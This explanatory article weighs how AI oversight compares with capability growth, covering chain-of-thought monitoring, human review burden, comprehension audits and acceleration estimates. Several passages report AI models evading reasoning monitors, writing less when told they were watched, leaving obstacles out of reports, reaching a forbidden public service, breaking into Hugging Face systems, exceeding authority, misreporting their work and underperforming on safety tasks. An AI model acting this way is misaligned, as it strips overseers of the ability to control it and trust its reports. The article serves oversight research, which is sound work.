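A model with this ability could in principle show a monitor harmless reasoning while doing something else. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that it was being monitored, and some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

Astra also appeared to behave better than its predecessor, triggering about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. But if a monitor depends on written reasoning, warnings could fall because the model behaves better, because its misbehaviour is harder to see, or both. Actions also leave evidence, so the problem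 is most serious for faults that only the reasoning would reveal.

The trend continued with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Transformer quotes OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak as saying that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now".

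A developer can replace its monitor with a better model at every release and still have weaker oversight if the new systems reveal less to it. OpenAI is investigating ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly, which would restore some of the lost access.

Fast detection helps only if someone acts on it. In September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has told members of Congress that it is developing automated shutdown.

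### More AI work for each person

For human overseers, Chan, Padarath and colleagues separate three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Achieved oversight is how much people and tools provide, which may be less than capacity because of cost or negligence. The toy function combines capacity and achieved oversight in O, so it cannot distinguish a company that cannot check its systems from one that could but doesn't.

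The demand for oversight has probably risen quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long the company's agents run, in eight-hour workdays. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked less than people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour. At that ratio, a researcher who spent two hours a day on review would have about 39 minutes for each full day of agent work. Li and colleagues caution that the 3.1 figure does not measure effective research labour, and an agent that spends hours waiting for an experiment may need little review.

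People still steered much of the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI adds that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. *Comprehension Audits* objects that intervention rates don't show whether people understand the code or just ask for another attempt when a result looks wrong.

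Anthropic reported that as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. A person can approve output without understanding how it works. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted in the same paper, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

The paper's own data come from leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. Code output rose while human review comments per line fell, and accounts that run fleets of agents received far fewer comments per line. Fewer comments could also mean that the code was better or that reviewers were using AI tools, so these figures are only indirect evidence that people understood less.

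The paper proposes measuring human understanding directly. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and require the people responsible for it to explain its design and behaviour without AI help. If they could not, work that depended on it would stop until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would have its permission to release suspended. Auditing only a sample would keep the burden modest, and regular results would show whether human understanding was rising or falling as models improved.

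Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest a complementary test for the whole oversight system. A company directs an AI to sabotage research in a realistic but isolated environment and records how often its usual safeguards catch the sabotage. A high catch rate would show that the safeguards can work, but the company would still have to find out whether people use them under the pressure of daily work.

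Supervising agents may also erode the skills that supervision requires, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. People who rarely do a task become worse at noticing when something is wrong. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. If companies train models on the approvals of inattentive users, the models learn from the errors those users let through.

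Much of this argument draws on research into older automation, so it does not establish how quickly the effect occurs with current agents. *Comprehension Audits* cites more direct evidence from randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is evidence against the effect, at least for people who already know their work.

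Mitchell and colleagues think better design can slow the decline. Developers could make agents pause at important decisions and present the information a reviewer needs. Employers could rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue, and have them keep practising the underlying skills. These measures would take time, and they would mostly preserve human ability at its present level; they could not make it rise as fast as C.

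### How fast the systems are moving

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models after pretraining. Loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower values are better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. When it reached about 0.76, the model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

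This does not mean that capability as a whole is growing seven times faster. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. The earlier rate of loss reduction was therefore unusually low. However, Pachocki expects each further reduction in loss to bring a larger gain in ability as models approach the minimum possible loss, which is unknown.

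Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a smaller increase on a broader measure. METR, which also studied Anthropic from the inside, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

In the earlier lag model example, an eight-month delay made the ratio of C to O 4. At twice the speed, the ratio would be 16, and at seven times the speed, about 16,000. To keep it at 4, the developer would have to cut the delay to four months at twice the speed and to about five weeks at seven times the speed. OpenAI's July and September releases were roughly two months apart, so replacing the overseer at each release would be often enough at twice the speed but not at seven times the speed.

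Progress on real work may be slower than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of tasks agents complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than well-known forecasts predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. If so, overseers have more time than the benchmarks imply, at least where a system has to handle messy work before it can do serious harm. But benchmarks would also overstate the progress of AI overseers, because checking messy work is itself a messy task.

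Developers can also slow C down. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done. Oversight can therefore delay a system, but restricting one model does not necessarily slow the company's research as a whole. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, increased use of other models offset about 85% of the fall in computing power.

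### The path for each kind of task

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not fit one joint path:

| Task | How oversight has changed as systems improved |
|---|---|
| Checking formal proofs | A fixed checker remains adequate |
| Reducing failures that have good benchmarks | Improves with AI labour, while people choose the tests |
| Watching what agents do | Monitors improve, but models reveal less of their reasoning |
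| Deciding which safety research is worth doing | No clear improvement with more capable models |
| Understanding AI-written research and code | Human attention per unit of work has probably fallen |

This pattern largely matches a distinction the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew in a 2025 essay on whether people can safely automate alignment research. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether a number goes up. They judge normal science by experiments, predictions and mathematics that others can check. They judge conceptual research, such as forecasting how future systems will behave, mainly by thinking about it, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way.

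Carlsmith is optimistic because progress in the first two can help with the third. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, testing debate protocols, improving ways to see inside models, and finding out when systems behave differently on tasks that people can't check. People would need AI that does alignment research safely at the level of the best human experts, but they wouldn't need to solve the whole alignment problem first, and they could keep evaluating the AI's work as it appeared. Carlsmith also argues that other industries will need better ways to check AI work, so companies will have commercial reasons to develop them.

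Chen, Wen and Kirchner's results are evidence that the first part of this plan works. The agents always had a score to improve, so the results do not yet extend far into normal science. TASTE gives reason for concern about the next step, because models chose poorly between proposals for empirical research, where Carlsmith expects evaluation to be easier. However, choosing a proposal is harder than checking a finished experiment, so weak judgment at that stage might waste effort without letting false results through.

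The pessimistic case is that automation will help capability research first. Carlsmith notes that much of this research already has metrics to improve, and loss is an unusually clear one. Scheming AI systems would make this worse, since they could sabotage safety research or withhold their best work on it while helping fully with capabilities. Astra showed no sign of scheming but had a similar effect, completing about 40% fewer items on safety work, the kind of research that is supposed to raise O.

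In the race model, a constant loss of that size would delay oversight without changing the long-run outcome, but a loss that grew with each generation could change it. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such gap and Astra did, but two models are too few to establish a trend. In one experiment, OpenAI removed the gap by subtracting the changes that a particular training dataset had made to the model, so the fault may be correctable now that researchers know about it. A similar fault that nobody noticed could persist through several generations of automated research.

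For tasks without a reliable test, the pessimists currently have better evidence. More capable models have not clearly become better judges, and people have less time to judge for themselves. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but thinks this progress is unlikely to be fast enough to let pretraining accelerate as much as it could. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on loss and other measures, and not cross it until they reach a specific goal, such as a successor to monitoring written reasoning. Carlsmith also considers restraint on capabilities extremely important, because even very good automated researchers need time to do the work. Under a limit like Pachocki's, C could not pass a set level until O had improved enough, so developers would choose the joint path instead of discovering it afterwards.
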